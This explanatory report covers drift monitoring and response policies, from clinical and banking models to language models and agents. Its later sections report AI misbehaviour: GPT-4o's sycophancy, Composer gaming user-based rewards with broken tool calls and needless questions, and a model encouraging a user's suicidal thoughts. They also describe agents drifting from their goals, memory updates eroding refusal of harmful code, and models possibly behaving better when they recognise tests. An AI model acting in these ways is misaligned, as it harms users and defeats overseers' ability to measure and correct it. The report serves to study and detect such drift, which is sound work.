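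Reviewers may ignore alarms even when they have time to review them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept an automatic reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational and covered ordinary clinical reminders, so the figure may not carry over to alarms from a drifting model.

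More recent work on sepsis describes the problem but does not quantify it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, says that even accurate models can fail if their alerts add to alert fatigue or reach the wrong person at the wrong time. It describes a study at 15 US medical centres in which hospital leaders said the major barriers included tuning the alerts and getting clinicians to accept them. Machine-learning models drew more distrust and confusion than rule-based ones.

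Reviewers can also trust the model too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

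This matters under drift because the model makes more mistakes just when the overseer is relying on people to catch them. By these figures, the most experienced readers would be right on about 80% of images if the model were wrong on 5% of them, but only 71% if it were wrong on 30%. The experiment took place outside normal clinical work, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the model's, which makes deference harder but takes more time. An overseer can also measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by adding known ones to the queue, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The override rate is a poorer measure because a low rate may mean that the model is good or that reviewers have stopped checking.

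### Oversight after launch

Many hospitals may have nobody formally assigned to oversee AI systems after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. The article doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies. Hospitals may also have had oversight that the studies didn't describe, so this evidence doesn't establish the title's claim that deployment ends clinician oversight.

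In a survey described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), about a quarter of US hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), which includes the Epic Sepsis Model among its four cases, argues that it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Michigan could act within weeks because nurses had somewhere to report the problem and a committee had the authority to switch the alerts off.

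### What developers may change without new review

In the United States, a major change to an authorised medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress created an exception in December 2022. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without a further submission.

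The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining every three months on the same inputs, as long as the new version detects at least 60% of cases in every age group. If a retrained version detects only 50% in patients over 80, the plan doesn't permit its release.

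Such a plan suits the routine retraining that repairs benign drift, but it helps much less with unforeseen changes. A plan written in 2019 would probably not have covered adapting a sepsis model for COVID-19, so the developer might have needed a new submission. The plan also governs only what the developer changes, so a hospital can still stop using the product, as Michigan did.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for the systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale and again after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

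Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. They must design each system so that people can oversee it, override its output and halt it in a safe state. The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation that has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

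These duties cover many medical devices and the credit scoring of individuals, such as a lender's model for judging applicants. The Act explicitly excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the imagined bank's fraud model.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Providers should check the current text of the Act before relying on either set of dates.

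## Rules for choosing a response

An overseer usually has to choose between these responses before the cause of a drift is certain. One way to choose is to estimate what each response would cost under each possible cause, then weight those costs by how likely the causes are. Suppose an alarm goes off at the hypothetical bank, which estimates these costs in thousands of euros:

| Response | Harmless drift | Repairable drift | Corrupted data |
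|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Retrain | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| Fall back, with human review | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Retraining is the most expensive mistake because the next model learns the fault. The expected cost of a response $a$ is

$$E(a)=\sum_{d}P(d)\,c(a,d)$$

where $P(d)$ is the probability of cause $d$ and $c(a,d)$ is the cost in the table. Three sets of probabilities lead to three different choices:

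| Harmless, repairable, corrupted | Continue | Retrain | Fall back | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 28 | 39 | 30 | Continue |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 48 | 68 | 30 | Fall back |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 20 | 10 | 30 | Retrain |

The same alarm could occur in all three rows, so evidence about its cause can change the right response. In the third row, for example, data checks have ruled out corruption, and repairable drift is more likely given a few early labels.

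The choice in this example depends most on $q$, the probability that the data are corrupted. Retraining costs $10+290q$ thousand euros on average, so it is cheaper than falling back only when $q$ is below about 7%. In the second row, a check that always revealed corrupted data would cut the expected cost from €30,000 to €14,000, so it would be worth up to €16,000 to the bank.

But the bank's estimates are rough, and small errors can change which response is cheapest. In the first row, falling back becomes cheapest if the probability of corruption is 12% instead of 10% and the probability of harmless drift is two points lower.

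### Drift2Act

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, automate a calculation of this kind. Their controller, Drift2Act, repeats four steps:

1. It collects evidence by comparing the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 from a period when the model worked well. The evidence vector, a list of five numbers, covers the distance between the two sets (MMD), how well a classifier can tell them apart, changes in the model's uncertainty and calibration, and the largest shift in any one group.
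2. It turns this evidence into probabilities for four states: no drift, covariate drift, real drift, and drift in one group only. It learns what each state looks like from simulated drifts.
3. It buys labels for a random sample of about 1,000 recent cases and computes an upper bound on the model's error rate for them.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it picks a cheap response: doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting to unlabelled inputs or buying more labels. If the bound exceeds the limit, the model abstains and hands cases to a fallback such as human review. The controller then schedules a rollback or, if it has rolled back too recently, a retraining.

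Within the limit, the probabilities from step 2 determine the choice. Lamaakal and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much each response reduces the error under each kind of drift. A score of 1 means the error falls by ten percentage points. Adapting scores 0.70 for covariate drift and 0.30 for real drift, while buying labels scores 0.25 and 0.75. If covariate drift is 60% likely and real drift 40%, adapting has the higher expected benefit, 0.54 against 0.45. If the probabilities are reversed, buying labels has the higher expected benefit, 0.55 against 0.46. The controller then subtracts a charge for each response's cost from its expected benefit.

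Drift2Act has no category for corrupted data, the most important cause in the bank's table. A broken feed would probably look like covariate drift, for which retraining has the highest estimated benefit. The bound might still trigger the fallback in time, but if a rollback were not possible, the controller would then schedule retraining on the faulty data.

The researchers compared the controller with a version that ignored the bound. They set an error limit of 20% and counted a violation at each step where the model exceeded it on the cases it still decided. They assigned 12 cost units to a retraining, 1.5 to a rollback, 0.3 to a step of fallback and 0.05 to a label.

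| Data | Violations without bound | With bound | Total cost without bound | With bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from several hospitals | 7 | 0 | 18.7 | 24.6 |
| Drawings and photographs | 11 | 1 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Small photographs, simulated drift | 8 | 0 | 16.8 | 21.2 |
| Product reviews | 6 | 0 | 17.9 | 23.5 |

By these figures, the bound prevented nearly all violations at a 26% to 32% higher cost. Adapting the model at every step had a much higher cost. On the tissue slides, that cost was 58.0, and three violations still occurred.

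The figures are hard to trust, partly because two of them conflict. The researchers define recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a drift until the error is back within the limit. They report a recovery time of 62 steps on the tissue slides, which should mean at least 62 violations, but they report zero.

The published formula for the bound doesn't fit the results either. The controller requests at most 64 labels per step, and with 64 labels the formula adds a margin of at least 31 percentage points. Even if the model made no mistakes, the bound would exceed the 20% limit and the controller would never leave fallback. The controller would need about 180 labels, with no mistakes by the model, to meet the limit even once. Yet a total cost of 24.6 allows at most 82 steps of fallback, so the experiments must have used a different bound or more labels than Lamaakal and colleagues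 describe.

The totals may also leave out most of the cost of computing the bound. The algorithm takes the labels for the bound from a separate budget of 3,000 and adds only the cost of the chosen response to the total. At 0.05 each, 3,000 labels would cost 150, about six times the reported total for the tissue slides.

The guarantee is sounder than the experiments. If the labels are a random sample of the recent window, then with 95% probability the model never keeps deciding cases while its error on that window exceeds the limit. But the guarantee covers only the average error over the window. If the error jumped from 5% to 50%, about 340 new cases would have to enter the window before its average error passed 20%, and their labels would arrive later still. The guarantee also doesn't cover the fallback, which might make more mistakes than the model.

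### Retrain-Alert-Rollback

Retrain-Alert-Rollback, or RAR, treats corrupted data separately. Sadeghian and colleagues, who designed it, run their data checks first and allow retraining only when three conditions, or gates, hold at once:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- At least 70% of the cases in the planned training window have labels.
- The model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points from its level before the drift.

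If the detector fires but another gate stays closed, RAR keeps the current model, alerts a person and monitors more closely. It can retrain later, once enough labels have arrived. The third gate measures how much performance the old model has lost. Retraining may not recover all of it, so RAR also tests every retrained model in a canary release.

A canary release gives a new model a small share of live traffic and compares it with the old one before full release. In RAR's first stage, the new model decides 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. In the second, it decides every case until another 600 have labels, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. At either stage, RAR rolls back if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, if it does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the incoming data fail the checks.

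To replace the old model for good, the new one must also pass a test on the cases that exactly one of the two got right:

$$z=\frac{n_{\text{new}}-n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}}+n_{\text{old}}}}\ge 1$$

If exactly one model is right on 100 cases, the new model needs to be right on 55 of them. An equally good model would pass this low bar about one time in six. Even so, 600 labels are too few to detect small gains reliably. If exactly one model is right on 10% of cases, 600 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.4 percentage points. Detecting a one-point gain with the same probability would take about 3,400 labels.

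RAR is also slow when labels are late, because it waits for them once before retraining and again in each canary stage. At a bank with a 30-day label delay, those waits alone would take 90 days.

### Why disagreement is a bad trigger for rollback

While the labels are missing, rolling back whenever the new model often disagrees with the old one works very badly if the labels have flipped. In a flip, cases that used to belong to one of two classes now belong to the other. Suppose the old model was right 90% of the time before the flip and is right 10% of the time after it, while a new model trained on the flipped labels is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the two models disagree on 82% of cases. A model that guessed at random would disagree with the old one on only 50%, so this rule would discard the good model more readily than the random one.

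RAR therefore stops a canary without waiting for labels only if the new model also gives the same answer to every case while the old model's answers to those cases still vary. A broken model that gives varied answers can pass this check, but it can't complete the canary without labels. If the labels take too long to arrive, RAR rolls back.

### Separate holds after a rollback

After a rollback, RAR blocks retraining for a while so that it doesn't repeat the same mistake. If corrupt data caused the rollback, nothing can override the block, but it ends as soon as 200 cases in a row pass the data checks. If the new model was simply poor, the block is shorter, and RAR can end it early if accuracy falls severely, the data are clean and enough labels are available.

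A single long hold could block retraining when a real drift follows a fault. Sadeghian and colleagues' first experiment failed to show this because an earlier rollback changed the timing. They then built a data stream in which the real drift began shortly after the fault ended. In all 30 runs, the single hold was still blocking retraining when that drift began. Accuracy over the whole stream was 62.5% with the single hold and 67.0% with separate holds. Because the researchers arranged the timing to produce the problem, the result shows that it can occur, but not how often it would.

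### When the gates and the canary paid off

Sadeghian and colleagues expected RAR never to do meaningfully worse than simpler policies. They tested this on 13 data streams, eight real and five made by adding drift or faults to real ones. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. The penalty for a retraining was a multiple of the penalty for one mistake. An alert carried 5% of the retraining penalty, and a rollback carried 20%.

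The researchers compared RAR mainly with four other policies: never responding, retraining at fixed intervals, retraining after every alarm, and retraining after every alarm with a canary but no gates. In the base setting, where one retraining counted as much as one mistake, RAR did not beat all four on any stream. Fixed-interval or alarm-triggered retraining had the best average score on every stream, though several policies tied on one stream without drift. RAR clearly beat alarm-triggered retraining on only three streams, and one of those results reversed with a different learner.

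This is partly a result of the price. If a retraining costs no more than one mistake in tens of thousands of predictions, there is little reason to hold back. When retraining cost more, RAR beat the first three rivals together on four streams, each within a limited range:

| Stream | Price of one retraining, in mistakes |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, fault followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
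| Forest types, gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, sudden drift added | 237 to 961 |

A simpler policy that retrains more often does better when an update costs less than each range, and doing nothing does better when it costs more. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the result depended on which cases the canary happened to send to the new model. For a bank that loses €50 per mistake, 146 mistakes come to €7,300. A nightly retraining that uses €50 of computing would be far below these ranges, while an update that staff must validate for a week might fall within them.

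A simpler rule that accounts for the price of retraining was often better still. It retrains after an alarm only if the lost accuracy, multiplied by the expected number of cases until the next alarm, exceeds that price. For example, a fall of five percentage points over 4,000 cases means 200 extra mistakes, so the rule would retrain at a price of 150 but not at 250. At prices of 1 and 10, this rule clearly beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams. At a price of 1,000, RAR won on five, partly because the simpler rule had almost stopped retraining on some of them.

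The canary rejected many models that would have helped, and it usually lowered the score. Without it, RAR scored higher on 11 streams, the same on one and lower on one. On the forest data, for example, RAR retrained about 60 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it, and the extra retraining raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Removing the canary also removes rollback, because RAR can roll back only during a canary. However, adding a canary to plain alarm-triggered retraining also lowered the score on 11 streams.

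The test closest to the bank's currency fault did not support rollback either. The researchers changed the units of some flight records and deleted other values, subtly enough that the data checks caught only 0.5% of the corruption. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back at least one new model after the fault began. It still made about 26,000 more mistakes than alarm-triggered retraining over roughly 540,000 records. One reason is that the label gate let RAR train on as few as 1,890 examples instead of 2,700, which hurt a learner that needed plenty of data.

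RAR did avoid many early updates. On the electricity data with sudden drift added, it retrained twice per run before that drift began, compared with 17 times for alarm-triggered retraining. Some of those 17 updates may have been useful, because the original data also drift. An overseer who has to get each update approved might still prefer RAR, even with a lower score.

### A rule that puts input drift first

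The threshold rule in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* is much simpler. It computes a drift score by averaging how far each input has moved, then checks whether the model's probabilities have become too inaccurate (a calibration failure) or its ranking of cases too poor (a ranking failure). The drift score decides which of these checks matter:

| Drift score | Neither check fails | Calibration fails | Only ranking fails |
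|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Moderate | Do nothing | Recalibrate | Do nothing |
| Large | Retrain | Retrain and recalibrate | Retrain and recalibrate |

The stated aim is to intervene "only when drift coincides with measurable reliability degradation", but the bottom row has the system retrain when drift is large even if neither check fails. It might therefore retrain in response to the bank's harmless December shoppers. It would also retrain on a large data fault, because it has no check for corruption. RAR's third gate would stop the December update, and its data checks are meant to stop retraining on corrupted data.

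The top row has the opposite problem. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same, the drift score remains low and the system does nothing, even when both checks fail. An overseer could fix both faults by allowing retraining only after a check fails and letting a severe failure trigger an investigation whatever the drift score.

The researchers tested the rule on about 1.35 million loans, with one decision a year from 2010 to 2018. They measured accuracy and volatility, which is the average yearly change in the model's AUROC and calibration error combined. They set the cost of each retraining at 5 and each recalibration at 1.

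| Policy | Average AUROC | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Threshold rule | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

The threshold rule saved 73% of the cost of yearly retraining and kept a little over 60% of its gain in AUROC. The evidence that the rule was more stable is much weaker. The 95% intervals for volatility overlap almost completely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the threshold rule and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining, and yearly retraining was less volatile when the researchers counted only changes for the worse.

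The drift thresholds were chosen using the same nine years of data that were used to test the rule. Slightly different thresholds led to one fewer recalibration in those nine years and a volatility of 0.035, which is worse than never updating. A lender setting thresholds in 2010 could not have known which choice would work. The test also assumes that the lender knows every outcome by the end of each year, although borrowers can default later.

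An overseer should value low volatility only once performance is good enough, because a model that guessed at random every year would have a steady AUROC of 0.5.

### Whether an average can capture rare, severe harm

An expected cost can include a rare disaster if the overseer knows its probability and cost. If one drift in 1,000 leads to a loss of €100 million, that possibility adds €100,000 to the expected cost of each drift, more than any response costs on average in the bank's example. But those numbers are hard to learn from tests. A test with 13 independent streams would have only about a 1.3% chance of including such a loss. Even if all 13 passed without a disaster, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence.

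RAR's score also gives every mistake the same weight, so a missed theft counts no more than a blocked purchase. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that weighting mistakes unequally could change how the policies rank. They added three measures of severe failure: the worst score in 30 runs, the largest fall in accuracy over 500 cases, and the time spent below the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Adding the canary to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the largest fall in accuracy on only six of the 13 streams.

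These measures can still miss rare harm. The 30 runs differ only in which cases the canary sends to the new model, so the worst run mostly reflects bad luck in that choice. All three measures also depend on the share of correct predictions, which hardly falls when a model misses rare frauds. A canary can miss them too. If one purchase in a thousand is fraudulent, 600 random purchases have a 55% chance of containing no fraud, and a new model that approves everything would then make no mistakes. The bank would have to add past frauds to the test or keep the canary running until it included enough new ones.

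An overseer can also limit the chance of severe harm and choose the response with the lowest expected cost within that limit. In the first row of the bank's probabilities, continuing has the lowest expected cost, at €28,000, but carries a 10% chance of losing €200,000. If the bank accepts at most a 5% chance of losing more than €100,000, it should fall back, which costs €2,000 more on average.

This rule still requires an estimate of a small probability, and it works here only because the bank's fallback costs the same whatever caused the drift. It would not help a hospital whose only alternative to its sepsis model is to check nobody.

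## Drift in language models and AI agents

Many answers from a language model have no single correct label, unlike a fraud score, which turns out to be right or wrong. Two summaries of the same report can both be good, and someone who asks whether to leave a job may never learn whether the advice was sound. An overseer therefore often has no sequence of errors to give a drift detector such as DDM. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so answers to the same prompt vary even when nothing has changed.

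A language model's behaviour can also change while its users keep asking for the same things. The table lists four possible sources of this change, which need different repairs. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and its context is the text it reads before each step.

| Source | What changes | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model's weights (its learned parameters) | Restoring the earlier version |
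| Serving fault | The software, settings or instructions around the weights | Repairing or reverting them |
| Training on user feedback | The weights, in whatever direction users reward | Restoring the earlier version and correcting the reward |
| An agent's growing context or memory | The text the model reads | Clearing the text or restoring an earlier copy |

### Repeating fixed test prompts

The most direct check is to ask the model the same questions before and after a possible change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worked out how large a change such a check can detect. Kaplan trained two small open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked each model 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take more resources or influence than its task needed. Another language model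 classified the answers.

Each model answered every question twice. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how much the score varies by chance, and the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. That came to about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. Halving these minimum changes takes four times as many questions. Rare behaviour is much harder to track, since an overseer needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a harmful-answer rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

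One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this hid most of the drift. The table compares each trained version with one trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training data | Fall in desired answers, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points |
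| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

An overseer who tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model trained on 75% harmful advice. The drift could then appear when an operator shortened or switched off the reasoning to save money. Larger models may behave differently, but testing both with and without reasoning takes little extra effort.

Fixed prompts also miss changes in traits they don't cover, and an overall score can hide a change in one trait. In a preliminary run across seven traits, Kaplan found no clear change in the overall score, although the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

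A model may also recognise the prompts as a test and behave better than it does with users. Two judging models rated Kaplan's prompts 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like test questions. Drift was no smaller on the most test-like prompts, which is reassuring about accidental drift but not about a model that deliberately hides its behaviour. Adding prompts drawn unpredictably from real use would make the test harder to recognise.

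### Drift in the judge

When a language model scores the answers, its own mistakes affect the result. Let $r$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured share is $sr+f(1-r)$, so the measured change between two versions of the model is

$$(s-f)\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

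Kaplan concludes that a fixed judge's biases cancel. When the model hasn't changed, the expected measured change is indeed zero, however bad the judge is. But the biases can still make a real change look smaller than it is. Kaplan's classifier caught 77% of known harmful medical answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers would be measured as 7.7.

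The cancellation fails if the judge changes. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful and an update to the judge raises its catch rate from 77% to 90%. The measured share of harmful answers rises from 15.4% to 18%, although the model has not changed. An overseer should therefore keep using the same version of the judge and save all the old answers. If the judge has to change, the new one can rescore those answers to set a new baseline.

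### Comparing samples of output

An overseer can also test whether a model's output has changed at all, without judging its quality. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with maximum mean discrepancy, the same distance that input monitors use. They measure the similarity of two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word):

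$$\kappa(y,y')=\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, at a 5% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced output that differed from that of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

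A customer of a closed model has no released weights to compare with, but can compare the model's current answers with answers saved earlier. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based alternative that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but also needs about 100 answers from a local copy of the model and access to that copy's word probabilities.

These tests don't show whether a change is harmful. On programming tasks, output distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. The test is also very sensitive to harmless updates. Training a model on programming examples changed how it continued Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect. The test is therefore most useful when the provider has announced no change.

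### Measuring traits inside the model

An overseer with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can look for changes there. Persona vectors, a method from 2025, start from a description of a trait such as sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and for those that don't:

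$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

The monitor then measures how far the model's activations have moved in that direction. Kaplan used related code to measure traits in the Qwen models. At 75% harmful advice, the power-seeking reading had reached 71% of its full shift, although the answers given with reasoning turned on had hardly changed.

But training on correct advice alone had already changed that reading by about twice as much as the harmful advice further changed it. A large change could therefore come from harmless training, so the overseer needs a harmlessly trained version of the model for comparison. Two training runs on the same data also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

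In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use a similar direction to track a model's drift during a conversation. They had three open models play characters such as a consultant or a ghost, then computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for these roles from the average for the default assistant. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping activations along this direction within a normal range reduced harmful responses without making the models less capable.

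### When users reward the wrong behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before release:

- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
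- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy.
- No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive user trial and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that the update had added to the training reward. A model that had learned to please users would do well in both. The testers' unease came from a different source, so it deserved more weight than another favourable rating. OpenAI had also tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal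 that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night, about three days after the release began, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when other measurements look good.

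Some companies now continually train their models on users' reactions. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, collects billions of tokens from interactions with its Composer model, turns them into rewards and produces a new version about every five hours. It checks each version for regressions before release. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's account, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions instead of editing.

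A model can raise its success rate by asking needless questions, even as it becomes less useful. Suppose a model makes 100 edits and users keep 80. It then learns to ask a question instead of attempting the 20 hardest edits, of which users would have kept only 8. Users now keep 72 of 80 edits, so the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but they get 8 fewer useful edits.

### Serving faults at Anthropic

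A model can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three faults in the systems that ran the models:

| Fault | Began | Remedy | Days until remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Fix on 4 September | 30 |
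| Out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September | 8 |
| The system sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | 9 to 18 |

Engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed the third fault, a deeper problem that the workaround had been hiding.

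User complaints were the first sign, but in early August Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff didn't immediately link the two. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, up from 0.8% at first. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

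Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases all missed the faults, partly, Anthropic says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The small share of affected requests made detection harder still. If a model passes 80% of 1,000 test questions, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests then go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the score falls by only 0.6 points. Model equality testing would do little better, since only about two of 250 sampled answers would come from the wrong server.

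Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. A test on a separate server can't detect a routing fault.

In spring 2026, users again complained before there was a diagnosis, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce delays. Its internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. A second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after an idle hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026). The third change, an instruction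 to write less, made the code worse and lasted four days.

Anthropic reports that it did not at first reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the tool. These changes, not the model itself, caused the problems. Overseers therefore have to record versions of the instructions, reasoning settings and memory handling as well as the weights.

### Goal drift in long tasks

An agent can drift during a single task as its context fills up. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal in a simulated investment firm, such as minimising the carbon emissions of its shareholdings. News articles and emails then pressed them towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering them to change. The score for goal drift is

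$$GD=\phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{pressure}}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal of maximising profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic instructions reduced these scores significantly. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

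Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models under the same pressure, but several began to drift when they took over a task from an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Other models often identified the right goal and bought the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A monitor should therefore check what an agent does, because an agent that has drifted may still state the right goal.

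Long programming sessions can also change how an agent communicates. *ContextEcho* (2026) put 25 test questions to 23 models at 12 points in a real session of 1,242 turns. Drift was common but depended strongly on the model, with average gaps from −0.15 to +0.83 on a judge's 0-to-3 scale.

Reminders can slow this kind of drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared ways of repeating a model's instructions in simulated conversations. All of them slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Using a monitor to decide when to repeat a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a regular schedule. Drift fell most when the monitor's measurements determined the reminder's content.

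### Agents that update themselves

Some agents save lessons from past tasks or train on data they generate. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a programming agent three rounds of tasks and let it save the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In models that trained on data they generated, safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps.

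An agent can also learn a misleading measure of success from its memory. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a customer-service agent learns that refunds correlate with good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked, which would raise customer satisfaction but lose the company money.

*SEABench* (2026) argues that comparing an agent's overall safety before and after such updates doesn't show which update caused a failure or rule out that it happened by chance. An overseer can test whether a particular memory caused the failure by repeating the task several times with and without it. If the failures mostly stop without the memory, removing it is a better fix than replacing the model.

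### How cheating spreads between agents

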